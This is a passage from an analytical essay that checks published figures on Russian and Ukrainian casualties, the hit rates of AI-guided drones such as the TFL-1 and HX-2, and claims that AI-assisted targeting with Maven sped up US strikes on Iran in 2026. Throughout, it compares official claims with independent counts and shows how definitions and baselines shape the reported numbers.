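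The biases have also changed over time. President Zelenskyy said on 31 July 2026 that almost 700,000 Russians had been killed, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 1, 2026* (2026). If Ukraine were still doubling the number, the true number would be about 350,000, but Russian offices had registered 490,000 deaths by the end of September. Kyiv's claim about Russian deaths is now close to the independent estimates, which the journalists published nearly four months later.

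### Working out the kill ratio

Radford and colleagues estimate 5.53 Russian losses for each Ukrainian one, with an interval of 1.6 to 14.5. Dividing their two death estimates gives 4.5. The published ratio is most likely an average over the model's many simulated outcomes, pulled up by the few in which very few Ukrainians died. The interval matters more than either figure, because at 1.6 the armies would be losing men at fairly similar rates, while at 14.5 Russia's position would be close to hopeless. The study supports very little beyond the claim that more Russians than Ukrainians died in the first year.

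CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026) covers the war up to June 2026. It puts casualties at 1.4 million Russians and 525,000 to 625,000 Ukrainians, which gives 2.2 to 2.7 Russian casualties for each Ukrainian one. Its estimates of 400,000 to 450,000 Russian deaths and 125,000 to 150,000 Ukrainian deaths give a ratio of 2.7 to 3.6.

The more widely reported figure was CSIS's statement that the ratio of Russian to Ukrainian casualties had "likely" risen to nearly 8 to 1 in the first half of 2026. Outlets including Gwara Media put it in a headline (*Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian military casualties is now 8:1*, 2026). Subtracting CSIS's previous totals from its new ones gives the same ratio. *Report warns combined casualties in Russia's war on Ukraine could soon hit* (Hrabchuk, 2026) gives the previous totals, which ran to December 2025, as 1.2 million Russian casualties and 500,000 to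 600,000 Ukrainian ones. Over the next six months, Russia's total rose by 200,000 and Ukraine's by 25,000.

CSIS seems to round each end of the Ukrainian range to the nearest 25,000. If so, a reported rise of 25,000 could reflect a true rise of anything up to 50,000. CSIS also puts Russia's monthly casualties at 30,000 to 34,000, or at least 180,000 in six months. The ratio of Russian to Ukrainian casualties could then be as low as 3.6 to 1, and it has no upper limit because the true Ukrainian rise could be close to zero. The reported ratio may be sound if CSIS had better evidence for Ukraine's recent losses, but the totals alone cannot support it.

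Official claims give the most extreme ratios. Ukraine's are about 13 to 1, and Russia's current ratio cannot be calculated because Moscow has not updated its count of its own dead since 2022. The table lists other sources. Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, July 8, 2026* (2026) lists casualty totals, including an estimate from a former Western official.

| Basis | Russian losses | Ukrainian losses | Ratio |
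|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv's claims, deaths | Almost 700,000 (July 2026) | 55,000 (February 2026) | About 13 |
| Radford and colleagues, deaths in the first year | 76,687 | 17,223 | 5.5 (1.6–14.5) |
| Russia Matters, casualties | 1,000,000 | 250,000–300,000 | 3.3–4.0 |
| CSIS, deaths | 400,000–450,000 | 125,000–150,000 | 2.7–3.6 |
| CSIS, casualties | 1.4 million | 525,000–625,000 | 2.2–2.7 |
| Named dead, Mediazona and UALosses | 286,000 | 106,285 | 2.7 |
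| Dead and missing, Mediazona and UALosses | About 700,000 | 212,071 | 3.3 |

Apart from Kyiv's claims and the first-year model, every estimate in the table lies between 2.2 and 4. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because CSIS uses Mediazona's data, British government estimates and interviews with officials. The two rows based on lists of names are the most independent check, although they assume that both volunteer projects find about the same share of the dead. If the Ukrainian list is more complete, the true ratio is higher. Some missing Ukrainians are prisoners who will come home, and excluding them would raise the ratio in the last row.

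Dividing the new Russian totals of 611,000 to 720,000 by CSIS's range for Ukrainian deaths gives a ratio of 4.1 to 5.8. This is probably too high, because the calculation corrects only the Russian count and extends it by three months. A range of about 2.5 to 6 would be defensible for deaths over the whole war. For the ratio to be 13, Ukraine's deaths would have to be about half the number that volunteers have already identified by name.

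### Do most Russian casualties now die?

Armies have long planned on about three wounded for each soldier killed, so that a quarter of casualties die. Ukrainian commanders say up to 70% of recent Russian casualties have been deaths, and in March 2026 Zelenskyy spoke of nearly two killed for each wounded, or about two-thirds. They explain, plausibly, that drones attack soldiers who are already wounded and that vehicles cannot reach the wounded across a strip that CSIS describes as 20 to 40 kilometres deep.

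Deaths make up a smaller share of casualties over the whole war. Zelenskyy's July totals, almost 700,000 dead out of about 1.6 million casualties, give 44%. CSIS's totals give 29% to 32%, but its estimate of deaths is too low. Dividing the journalists' 700,000 deaths by the General Staff's casualty total at the end of September, about 1.54 million, gives 46%.

This allows a rough test of the 70% figure. The General Staff counted 326,900 Russian losses from January to September 2026 and about 1.21 million before that. If 70% of this year's casualties died, that is 229,000 of the 700,000 deaths, and the remaining 471,000 are 39% of earlier casualties. With the lower estimate of 611,000 deaths, the earlier share would be 32%. Both shares are plausible, since Radford and colleagues' totals imply 35% for Russia's first year. The totals are therefore consistent with the claim that most Russian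 casualties now die, but they don't prove it, because a constant 46% throughout the war would fit just as well. On the one day for which the Unmanned Systems Forces published a split between killed and wounded, 35% of the Russians they hit were dead on film.

The new estimate of 700,000 deaths is not directly comparable with the earlier estimate of 352,000 by the end of 2025, because the earlier one left out men whose deaths the state had not yet registered. Subtracting one from the other would give 348,000 deaths in nine months, more than all the casualties the General Staff reported for that period.

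The share matters whenever someone converts casualties into deaths or the reverse.

| Share of casualties who die | Deaths among October's 54,400 Russian losses | Casualties implied by 700,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,600 | 2.8 million |
| 46% | 25,000 | 1.5 million |
| 70% | 38,100 | 1.0 million |

Applied to October, the old rule of thumb gives about a third as many deaths as Ukrainian commanders would estimate. Applied in reverse, it implies that 700,000 deaths would mean 2.8 million casualties. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Invisible veterans* (2026) cites a cautious estimate that 1.5 to 1.6 million contract and mobilised soldiers had fought in Ukraine by May 2026, and a higher estimate of 2.5 million. A man can be wounded more than once, but 2.8 million casualties would still be hard to reconcile with either estimate. The share of Russian casualties who died is almost certainly well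 above the traditional rate.

The same check raises some doubt about the estimate of 700,000 dead. Putin and Ukrainian officials both say that up to 700,000 Russian troops are still in Ukraine. If 1.6 million served and 700,000 died, only about 200,000 can have gone home. Novaya Gazeta Europe, using the older death toll, estimated that at least 400,000 had. Either many more than 1.6 million men served, which is likely because that cautious estimate excludes volunteers, or the death toll is somewhat too high.

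### Why the ratio does not measure a weapon

CSIS attributes the rise to 8 to 1 "in large part" to Ukraine's drones, including AI-enabled ones. The ratio alone cannot show this, because it reflects every cause of the difference in losses, including how often each army attacks. In a hypothetical war, two armies have identical weapons, and in every battle the attacker suffers 300 casualties and the defender 100. If army A attacks in eight battles out of ten, it suffers 2,600 casualties and army B suffers 1,400, a ratio of 1.9 to 1.

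Medical care also affects the kill ratio. If 46% of army A's casualties die and 24% of army B's do, as CSIS's figures imply for the war in Ukraine, army A has 1,196 dead and army B has 336. The kill ratio is then 3.6 to 1, the top of the CSIS range for deaths, even though neither army has better weapons.

Real armies differ in more ways than these. CSIS itself lists Russia's strategy of attrition, poor training, corruption, low morale and failure to combine infantry with other arms. Russian headquarters often send small squads forward to draw fire and reveal Ukrainian positions. The defenders have trenches, mines, anti-tank obstacles and artillery. Early in 2026, SpaceX limited Russian access to its Starlink satellite network, which probably disrupted Russian command. Several of these factors work through drones or alongside them, and we cannot separate their effects with a kill ratio any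 better than with a casualty share.

The case for drones is still strong. Ukraine attacked in several areas in early 2026, which should have raised its own losses, yet CSIS estimates that they grew more slowly than before. Ukraine also rarely sends infantry on foot into the zone that drones watch, so drones may improve the ratio as much by keeping Ukrainians out of danger as by killing Russians. Neither effect requires AI. CSIS describes one AI-assisted drone, the Hornet, which recognises targets and decoys and guides itself at the end of its flight, but gives no count of the casualties it has caused.

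A better test would compare stretches of front where the same army attacked in the same way with different numbers of drones, or the same stretch before and after a supply of drones arrived. This would require weekly losses for both sides in each place. Ukraine publishes Russian losses by sector for some of its forces but doesn't publish its own losses, so outsiders can calculate at most the Russian side of the kill ratio.

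## Testing claims that AI raises drone hit rates

If AI makes drones better, the improvement should appear sooner and more clearly in hit rates than in casualty figures. A hit rate depends on how individual drones perform against their targets, while casualty figures such as kill ratios reflect everything that two armies do.

The best-known figure comes from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, published in March 2025. She wrote that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. She was mainly writing about terminal guidance.

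Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She bases the two ranges on the agreement of several interviewees from different military organisations and companies. She describes no trial and gives no number of launches. Soldiers would notice if drones that used to miss began to hit, so their agreement is some evidence. But some interviewees may have been selling guidance software, and people in a small industry may have heard the figures from one another, like the officials who quoted drones' share of casualties.

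### The gain depends on the baseline

Bondar gives three estimates of how much AI raises drone hit rates, and they do not quite match. She writes that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, but she also gives success rates that rise from 10–20% to 70–80%, which is a gain of 3.5 to 8 times. She also writes that crews need one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine, which is a gain of 4 to 9 times.

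She also reports that front-line operators told her ordinary FPV missions succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50%. A guided drone that hits 70 to 80% of the time is therefore only 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely to hit as one flown by a highly skilled operator.

The baseline hit rate also depends on which missions are counted. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) described six months in 2024 and 2025 as a volunteer on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. In his records, 43% of sorties hit the intended target and exploded. The rate dropped to between 20 and 30% when he included missions that commanders requested but the crew declined because of weather, faults or jamming.

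| Baseline | Hit rate without guidance | Gain if guided drones hit 70–80% |
|---|---|---|
| Bondar's main range | 10–20% | 3.5–8 times |
| Ordinary FPV missions | 10–15% | 4.7–8 times |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 1.4–2.7 times |
| Jajcay's crew, missions flown | 43% | 1.6–1.9 times |
| Jajcay's crew, missions requested | 20–30% | 2.3–4 times |

The same crew's results could therefore support a claim of "almost double" or "four times". The larger number would be fair only if the 70 to 80% figure for guided drones also included missions that crews declined, and Bondar does not say whether it does.

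### What guidance could have fixed

Jajcay also recorded why sorties failed, so we can work out the most that better guidance could have helped his crew. Enemy jamming caused 31% of sorties to fail. Ukrainian jamming caused about 3% to fail, and interference from other drones caused about another 3%. In about 10% of sorties, the drone reached the target but did not explode. If these categories don't overlap, about 10% of sorties failed for other reasons, such as pilot error or dead batteries.

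Of the 53 drones that reached their targets, 10 (about 19%) failed to explode, and guidance software does not fix a bad fuse. If guidance had brought every drone to its target, the crew's hit rate would therefore have risen from 43% to 81%, or 1.9 times. For a crew like this, a hit rate of 70 to 80% is close to the ceiling, and a fourfold gain is impossible.

The real gain would have been smaller, because guidance takes over only late in the flight. Bondar describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable jammers protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, and guidance works well against them because the drone locks on before it enters the jammed area. Long-range jamming covers much larger areas and can cut the link before the pilot has found a target. The Ukrainian manufacturer who called the technology "raw" in May 2025 described the same problem, according to the Institute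 for the Study of War, saying that crews struggled to get quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target. If guidance had saved only half of the sorties that Jajcay's crew lost to jamming and interference, the hit rate would have reached about 58%, or 1.3 times the actual rate.

This calculation leaves out the extra missions that guided drones might make possible. A crew might accept missions it would otherwise decline, and a novice might fly missions that once needed an expert. Bondar reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. Both changes would add hits, but they would also add difficult missions and missions flown by novices to the denominator of the hit rate. The army could therefore hit far more targets without its hit rate rising.

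A guided hit may also do less damage. Bondar notes that current systems strike within a "reasonable impact radius", so the drone will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thin.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

Not all front-line commanders have seen a large gain. A National Guard drone commander called Michael said his unit had tested AI guidance a couple of times with "quite inconclusive" results, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*, a summary of an article by the drone writer David Hambling from around the start of 2025. He said the software could lock on only when the target stood out clearly from its background, and that a skilled pilot with well-configured equipment could match the 80% hit rate that developers claimed.

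Michael thought guidance would be most useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads. If crews use it that way, simply comparing the hit rates of guided and unguided drones will mislead. Suppose drones hit vehicles on roads 60% of the time and soldiers in woodland 10% of the time, with or without guidance. If crews send 80% of their guided drones at vehicles but only 20% of their unguided ones, the guided drones will hit 50% of the time and the unguided ones 20%. Guidance would appear to multiply the hit rate by 2.5 even though it had no effect.

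A fair comparison would hold at least these things constant:

- The kind of target, whether it is moving, and whether another weapon has already hit it. The vast majority of Jajcay's sorties were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already struck.
- The jamming, both around the target and along the route, which in practice means flying in the same sector during the same days.
- The pilots, because guidance should help a novice more than an expert.
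- The weather and light.
- The treatment of failures. Jajcay found that a quarter of drones had a fault that prevented take-off, and a maker who leaves these out will report a higher rate than a crew that counts every drone it unpacks.

The simplest way to test whether AI guidance raises hit rates is to assign it at random. Pilots switch guidance on in flight, so a crew could accept a mission and then draw lots to decide whether the pilot may use it. If guidance raised the hit rate from 15% to 75%, about a dozen launches with it and a dozen without would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a rise from 43% to 60% would take about 135 of each. Ukrainian crews log well over a million missions a month, so the army could run either trial in a few days.

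### The manufacturer's version

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells the TFL-1, one of the most prominent guidance modules. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said in Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* that the module had made strikes 2 to 4 times as effective while raising costs by about 10%. Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results* reports the company's claim as 2 to 5 times.

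Other sources soon repeated the claim without attribution. A company notice on Censor.NET, *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified*, presented the increase of 2 to 4 times as a property of the drone. In 2026 Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race* reported that "data suggests" AI makes even a rookie pilot four times as effective, without saying whose data. The figure could come from Azhnyuk, Bondar or another source.

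The only test result in circulation for the TFL-1 is ten hits from ten launches, which UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reported and RBC-Ukraine relayed from the French newspaper Le Monde. The result is not conclusive, because a drone with a true hit rate of 69% would match it in about one of every 40 such tests. The bigger doubt is whether those launches resembled ordinary missions, since soldiers testing a new module usually choose a clear day and a visible target.

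Units that bought the module after the test evidently thought it worked. Their purchases are evidence of some gain, but not of a large one, because an add-on that raises a drone's price by 10% pays for itself once it raises the hit rate by 10%. An army would buy it whether it multiplied the hit rate by 1.2 or by 4.

Crews also have a reason to credit the software. According to Scroll.media, a confirmed kill with a guided drone earns an extra point, worth roughly 10,000 hryvnias of equipment. A crew that flew a module-equipped drone entirely by hand therefore has no reason to say so. But awarding this bonus requires someone to record which kills involved a guided drone. The ministry therefore probably has a record of those kills, but to calculate a hit rate it would also need a record of the guided drones that missed.

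### The dispute over the HX-2

The German company Helsing makes the HX-2, a 12 kg attack drone that uses AI to find and follow targets. It costs far more than an FPV drone and flies up to 100 km, so its results do not apply directly to FPV drones. But its published results are the most varied of any AI drone's, and they differ sharply.

UNITED24 Media relayed reports that Helsing's HX-2 drone had hit its target in all 17 launches in a secret German trial in October 2025. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Ukraine was holding off on new orders. Kyiv Post noted that Bloomberg based its report on a presentation and conversations with five people. Three of them said that jamming near the front cut the link between drone and operator, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026). The newspaper Welt then found a Ukrainian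 document that listed five hits in 14 cases. Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate* covers both investigations, including Bloomberg's finding that only 25% of the drones in one front-line test managed to launch.

Helsing (2026) rejected the claim about launch failures and replied that the HX-2 had scored at or very near 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, and that the unit that tested it at the front had asked for over 1,000 more. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* reported that officials and company representatives also argued that the five hits in 14 reflected an earlier configuration. In June, Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills* (2026) reported 15 hits and two near-misses in an American-led exercise in Lithuania that included electronic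 warfare.

| Setting | Hits | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| German trial, October 2025 | 17 of 17 | 100% | 80–100% |
| Ukrainian front, reported early 2026 | 5 of 14 | 36% | 13–65% |
| Exercise in Lithuania, reported June 2026 | 15 of 17 | 88% | 64–99% |

The intervals account only for chance and assume the launches in each row were alike. The German and Ukrainian intervals do not overlap, so chance does not explain the gap. The conditions, the drone's version or the counting must have differed.

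The two unfavorable reports do not fully agree either. If only a quarter of the drones launched, no more than a quarter could have hit, yet the Ukrainian document gives a hit rate of 36%. Either the reports cover different tests or the 14 cases include only drones that got into the air. In the second case, if both rates applied to the same drones, about 9% of the HX-2s that crews tried to launch would have hit.

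DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) shows how a hit rate depends on which attempts are counted. Its reporter watched a crew near Pokrovsk try to launch an HX-2. The motor failed to start. On the second try the drone took off, but the sky clouded over, the pilot had trouble navigating, and the crew gave up. On its next deployment, without the reporter, the crew hit a truck. If hitting the truck took one launch, the crew's hit rate can correctly be given as one in three launch attempts (33%), one in two flights (50%), or one in one attack (100%).

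Soldiers' views of the HX-2 are mixed. The crew's commander praised its speed and said it was hard to shoot down, but also that it was vulnerable to electronic warfare and could not tell whether a target was already destroyed. A sergeant in the unit said that Helsing's older and simpler HF-1 had also started badly, improved after feedback, and now hit more than 50% of targets near Pokrovsk. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* relayed a Ukrainian state media feature in which soldiers of the 59th Brigade said the HX-2 succeeded in about 80% of launches. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and it did not answer a question about the current hit rate.

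That caution is hard to reconcile with the company's confidence in January, but it is the better guide. The test-range results are probably accurate, but they show what the drone can do when everything works. Front-line results matter more for forecasts about war, and those are still few, old or anecdotal.

### The Patriot missile in 1991

The Patriot missile is a famous earlier example of the gap between a weapon's announced and demonstrated performance. The United States used it during the Gulf War to defend Saudi Arabia and Israel against Iraqi Scud missiles. In February 1991, President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Patriot factory that the missile had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged, or 98%.

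After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army claimed that Patriot missiles had succeeded against about 80% of the Iraqi Scuds they engaged in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel. In 1992 it lowered these figures to about 70% and 40%. That September the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that only about 9% of engagements had the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead. The Army had high confidence that warheads were destroyed in about 25%. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied television footage and argued that the true rate might be even lower.

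Much of the drop came from the meaning of "intercept." An Army general explained to Congress that it had meant that a Patriot and a Scud crossed paths in the sky, whether or not the warhead was destroyed. The Army also based many of its later successes on a lack of damage on the ground, although a Scud could land in empty desert or fail to explode even if no Patriot had hit it.

The auditors concluded that nobody had collected the data needed to know how often the Patriot succeeded, so 9% was not their estimate of its success rate. Claims about AI-guided drones have similar problems. The high figure comes from people who build and operate the weapon, the definition of success is loose, and there is no published record of failures. Ukraine has one large advantage over the US Army of 1991, since a second drone often films the result. It could settle the question by releasing counts from records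 it already keeps.

### How widely AI guidance has spread

Even a correct hit rate is little use for judging AI's effect on the war without knowing how many drones have the software. Bondar found that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly 2 million. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither army was yet using AI drones at scale, and both had turned to fibre-optic drones instead.

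Guidance then spread quickly. On 15 September 2025 The Fourth Law and Vyriy, one of Ukraine's largest drone makers, announced that the widely used Vyriy-10 would come with guidance as standard, as Litnarovych reported for UNITED24 Media. Azhnyuk expected most front-line drones to have such systems within six to nine months, or by about June 2026. DroneXL (2026) wrote that last-mile targeting was already standard practice across Ukraine's FPV fleet by October 2025, and that modules sold for around $70.

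These accounts conflict slightly. In September, the man selling the modules did not expect most drones to have them until the following year, so most drones are very unlikely to have had them in October. "Standard practice" more likely meant that many units used guidance routinely.

By 2026, reports consistently describe AI as helping drones hit their targets. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) wrote in July that FPV drones received AI targeting on a large scale from 2025, and that medium-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026, hitting Russian supply convoys from the spring. He thinks Jajcay was right to be disillusioned at the time, but that AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. CEPA, a Washington think tank, described a strike on a vehicle about 20 km from the launch point in which the software held its lock despite a patchy radio link.

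The best available figures are counts of users. UAS Vision reported that about 20 brigades used the TFL-1 guidance module, and razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* later reported more than 50 units. A brigade can contain several units, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. Other companies sell guidance too, and a unit that uses the TFL-1 may fit it to every drone or to a few. Ukraine made close to 3 million FPV drones in 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, so equipping half of a year's output would take about 1.5 million modules. The ministry's published counts do not separate guided drones, so forecasters have to guess what share are guided.

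### Working out AI's contribution

Suppose an army launches *N* drones, and an unguided drone hits with probability *p*. A fraction *f* of the drones have AI guidance, which makes each of them *r* times as likely to hit. The total number of hits is

Np(1 − f) + Nprf = Np[1 + f(r − 1)]

Without guidance the army would have scored *Np* hits, so the extra hits are *Npf(r − 1)*. As a share of all hits, they are

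AI's share = f(r − 1) / [1 + f(r − 1)]

In 2024, 10,000 of 2 million drones had AI guidance, so *f* was 0.5%. If guided drones hit four times as often as unguided ones (*r* = 4), AI's extra hits were 0.015 / 1.015, or 1.5% of all hits. If half the drones had guidance, the share would be 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%.

| Fraction of drones with guidance | Gain of 1.4 times | Gain of 2 times | Gain of 4 times |
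|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 4% | 9% | 23% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% | 60% |

The 2024 row changes little with the disputed gain in hit rate. However much AI guidance helped a single drone, it had almost no effect on the war that year, unless far more drones had it than the contracts show, which Bondar thought possible. If half of drones have AI guidance, AI's share ranges from a sixth to three-fifths, depending on the size of the gain.

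The share of hits made by guided drones is easy to confuse with the share that depends on guidance. With *f* = 50% and *r* = 4, guided drones make 80% of all hits, because they score four for every one by the other half. But a quarter of those hits would have happened without guidance. An official who says that AI drones score 80% of hits could therefore be right, even though removing the AI would reduce total hits by only 60%.

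The formula also tests a claim that Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* drew from Bondar's report. Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, up from 0.5%. Since each AI-guided drone would be three or four times as likely to hit, the article concluded that this was "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power".

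Raising the share of drones with AI guidance from 0.5% to 50% increases total hits from 1.015*Np* to 2.5*Np* at *r* = 4, a factor of about 2.5. At *r* = 3 the factor is about 2. Even if every drone had guidance, hits would rise only about fourfold at *r* = 4, because guidance multiplies each drone's hit rate by four. With the largest gain that Bondar's ranges allow, *r* = 8, a 50% share increases hits by a factor of only 4.3. The claimed twelve-fold increase is therefore about five times too high at *r* = 4, and reaching it would take nearly five times as many drones. The article's figure of about a million AI drones is half of the 2024 total, which implies no increase in the number of drones.

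Verified drone hits rose nearly 2.5 times between January and October 2026, about what the formula gives for half the fleet at *r* = 4. This match is not confirmation, because the formula assumes that the number and kind of missions stay the same. But in 2026 Ukraine contracted for far more drones, and crews turned increasingly to targets other than soldiers.

The estimate must also account for fibre-optic drones, which Vivdych reported make up 70% of those the National Guard uses. Terminal guidance helps these drones much less because jamming cannot cut their connection. If all the remaining 30% had guidance and hit four times as often as unguided radio drones, AI would account for 47% of hits, assuming fibre-optic drones hit as often as unguided radio drones. If fibre-optic drones hit twice as often as unguided radio drones, AI's share would fall to 35%. Without working guidance, the National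 Guard would presumably have put some of that 30% on cables as well, which would further reduce the number of hits attributable to AI.

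## Testing claims that AI speeds up targeting

Decision-support systems are used before anyone launches a weapon, so claims about them concern the number of targets and the hours taken, not hits. The most prominent claim is about the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

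*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that Maven puts radar, satellite, drone and intercept data on one map, marks possible targets, and suggests which unit should strike them and with what weapon. Since late 2024 it has also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The count of 1,000 targets is fairly solid, but the evidence for the "tenfold" claim, and for AI as the cause, is much weaker.

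### The official counts

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the figure in a 2 March briefing, which Iran Watch transcribes in *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). Defense One (2026) took the same number from fact sheets and statements by Central Command (the US headquarters for the Middle East) and other units.

Central Command then kept a running total of targets struck. Phillips (2026), in *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours*, reported it at three days, and Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* reported it at 100 hours. Two Kurdistan24 articles give later totals, *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* (2026) and *12,300 Targets Struck, 13,000 Combat Flights in One Month of Iran Campaign* (2026). The other totals come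 from Central Command's own fact sheets, including *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and the 6 April *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

| Time since the start | Targets struck so far | New targets per day since the last count |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 48 hours | Over 1,250 | 250 |
| 72 hours | Over 1,700 | 450 |
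| 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | 260 |
| 10 days | Over 5,000 | 510 |
| 13 days | About 6,000 | 330 |
| 29 days | Over 11,000 | 310 |
| About 33 days | Over 12,300 | 330 |
| 38 days | Over 13,000 | 140 |

The totals are consistent in that they never fall, and the 13,000 that the White House announced on 8 April matches Central Command's sheet from two days earlier. The match gives no extra reason to trust the count, because the White House almost certainly repeated Central Command's figure. The average over 38 days is about 340 targets a day, a third of the opening day's number.

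Official figures for munitions are less consistent. Caine said that US forces had delivered "tens of thousands" of pieces of ordnance in about two days. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* (2026) reports that they hit nearly 2,000 targets in 100 hours with "more than 2,000 munitions". The first figure works out to at least 16 munitions per target and the second to about one. Caine may have misspoken or counted cannon shells and other items that the second figure leaves out.

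The unclear meaning of "target" is a bigger problem. Gulf News notes that Central Command's targets include individual missile batteries, radars, bunkers and launchers as well as whole installations. A base with five launchers, two radars and a bunker could therefore count as one target or eight. The sheets list types of target but do not define the unit or specify whether a site hit twice counts twice.

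The definition of a target can reverse a comparison with earlier wars. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical report on the first 30 days of the invasion of Iraq, counts aim points, the exact spots where bombs should land. Its categories add up to 19,898 aim points struck, or 663 a day. Pilots struck 15,592 of these while supporting ground troops or searching assigned areas for Iraqi forces. The other 4,306 amount to 144 a day. Central Command averaged about 370 targets a day in its first month over Iran, which is little more than half the 2003 rate if all the aim points count, but about two and a half times the 2003 rate if only the 4,306 do.

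### The opening day beside earlier ones

If 1,000 targets a day was a tenfold increase, US forces could hit only about 100 a day before Maven, but plans for two earlier US-led air campaigns exceeded that rate. David Deptula, who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, wrote in *Effects-Based Operations* (2001) that the plan for its first 24 hours contained 152 separate targets, not counting army units and anti-aircraft missile sites. When the main air attack of the 2003 invasion began, General Richard Myers, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the coalition would hit several hundred military targets over the next 24 hours.

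Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of the Iran campaign, made a much smaller claim than CSIS. He said the campaign's first 24 hours were "nearly double the scale" of the opening of the 2003 air war, according to the Washington Examiner. He did not say whether he meant targets, flights or bombs.

| Opening day | Targets | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, January 1991 | 152 | Separate targets in the plan, without army units and missile sites |
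| Iraq, March 2003 | Several hundred | Military targets, as announced when the attack began |
| Lebanon, September 2024 | 1,300 to 1,600 | Targets that Israel said it struck |
| Iran, February 2026 | Over 1,000 | Targets that US forces said they struck |

Israel's attack on Hezbollah in Lebanon on 23 September 2024 is the closest match in size. The Israeli military first announced about 1,300 targets, then about 1,600. The attack is a poor baseline for war without AI, because Israel also uses software to propose targets, but it shows that Maven is not necessary for a day of strikes on this scale. Israel had spent years collecting intelligence on Hezbollah, and its aircraft had only a short flight to Lebanon.

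Several things besides AI changed between 1991 and 2026. Less than 10% of the bombs that US aircraft dropped in 1991 were guided, compared with 68% of the coalition's munitions in the first month of 2003. An aircraft carrying four guided bombs can attack four targets in one flight, whereas earlier pilots often needed many bombs for one target. Cruise missiles don't require an aircraft over the target.

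The number of aircraft matters too. In 2003 the coalition's 735 fighters and 51 bombers flew about 20,700 sorties in 30 days, or roughly one for each aim point struck. Central Command reported 13,000 combat flights and 12,300 targets in the first month over Iran, also about one flight per target. The match could be a coincidence, since Central Command may define "combat flights" differently from the sorties counted in 2003. But it would be expected if the number of aircraft and crews had limited the pace of both campaigns.

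Planners also had time to prepare their target lists. In 1991 they had five months, during which the list of strategic targets grew from 84 to more than 470. Caine described the Iran strikes as the result of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against "this particular target set", and his prepared remarks did not mention AI. The number of targets hit on an opening day mostly reflects how many aircraft and missiles a country can launch at once against a list it already has. The fall from 1,000 targets on the first day to about 250 on the second fits that explanation.

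### What AI could have added

An air force cannot strike more targets in a day than it has ready, or more than its aircraft and missiles can reach. If 1,500 targets are ready and the force can reach 1,000, software that raises the list to 15,000 adds no strikes. Faster analysis adds strikes when the force has plenty of aircraft but too few targets.

Iraq in 2003 looks more like a case of too many targets than too few. Commanders nominated 30,542 aim points, and their aircraft struck about 19,900. The comparison is rough because many strikes in support of ground troops hit targets that were not on any list, but a shortage of nominations did not limit the campaign.

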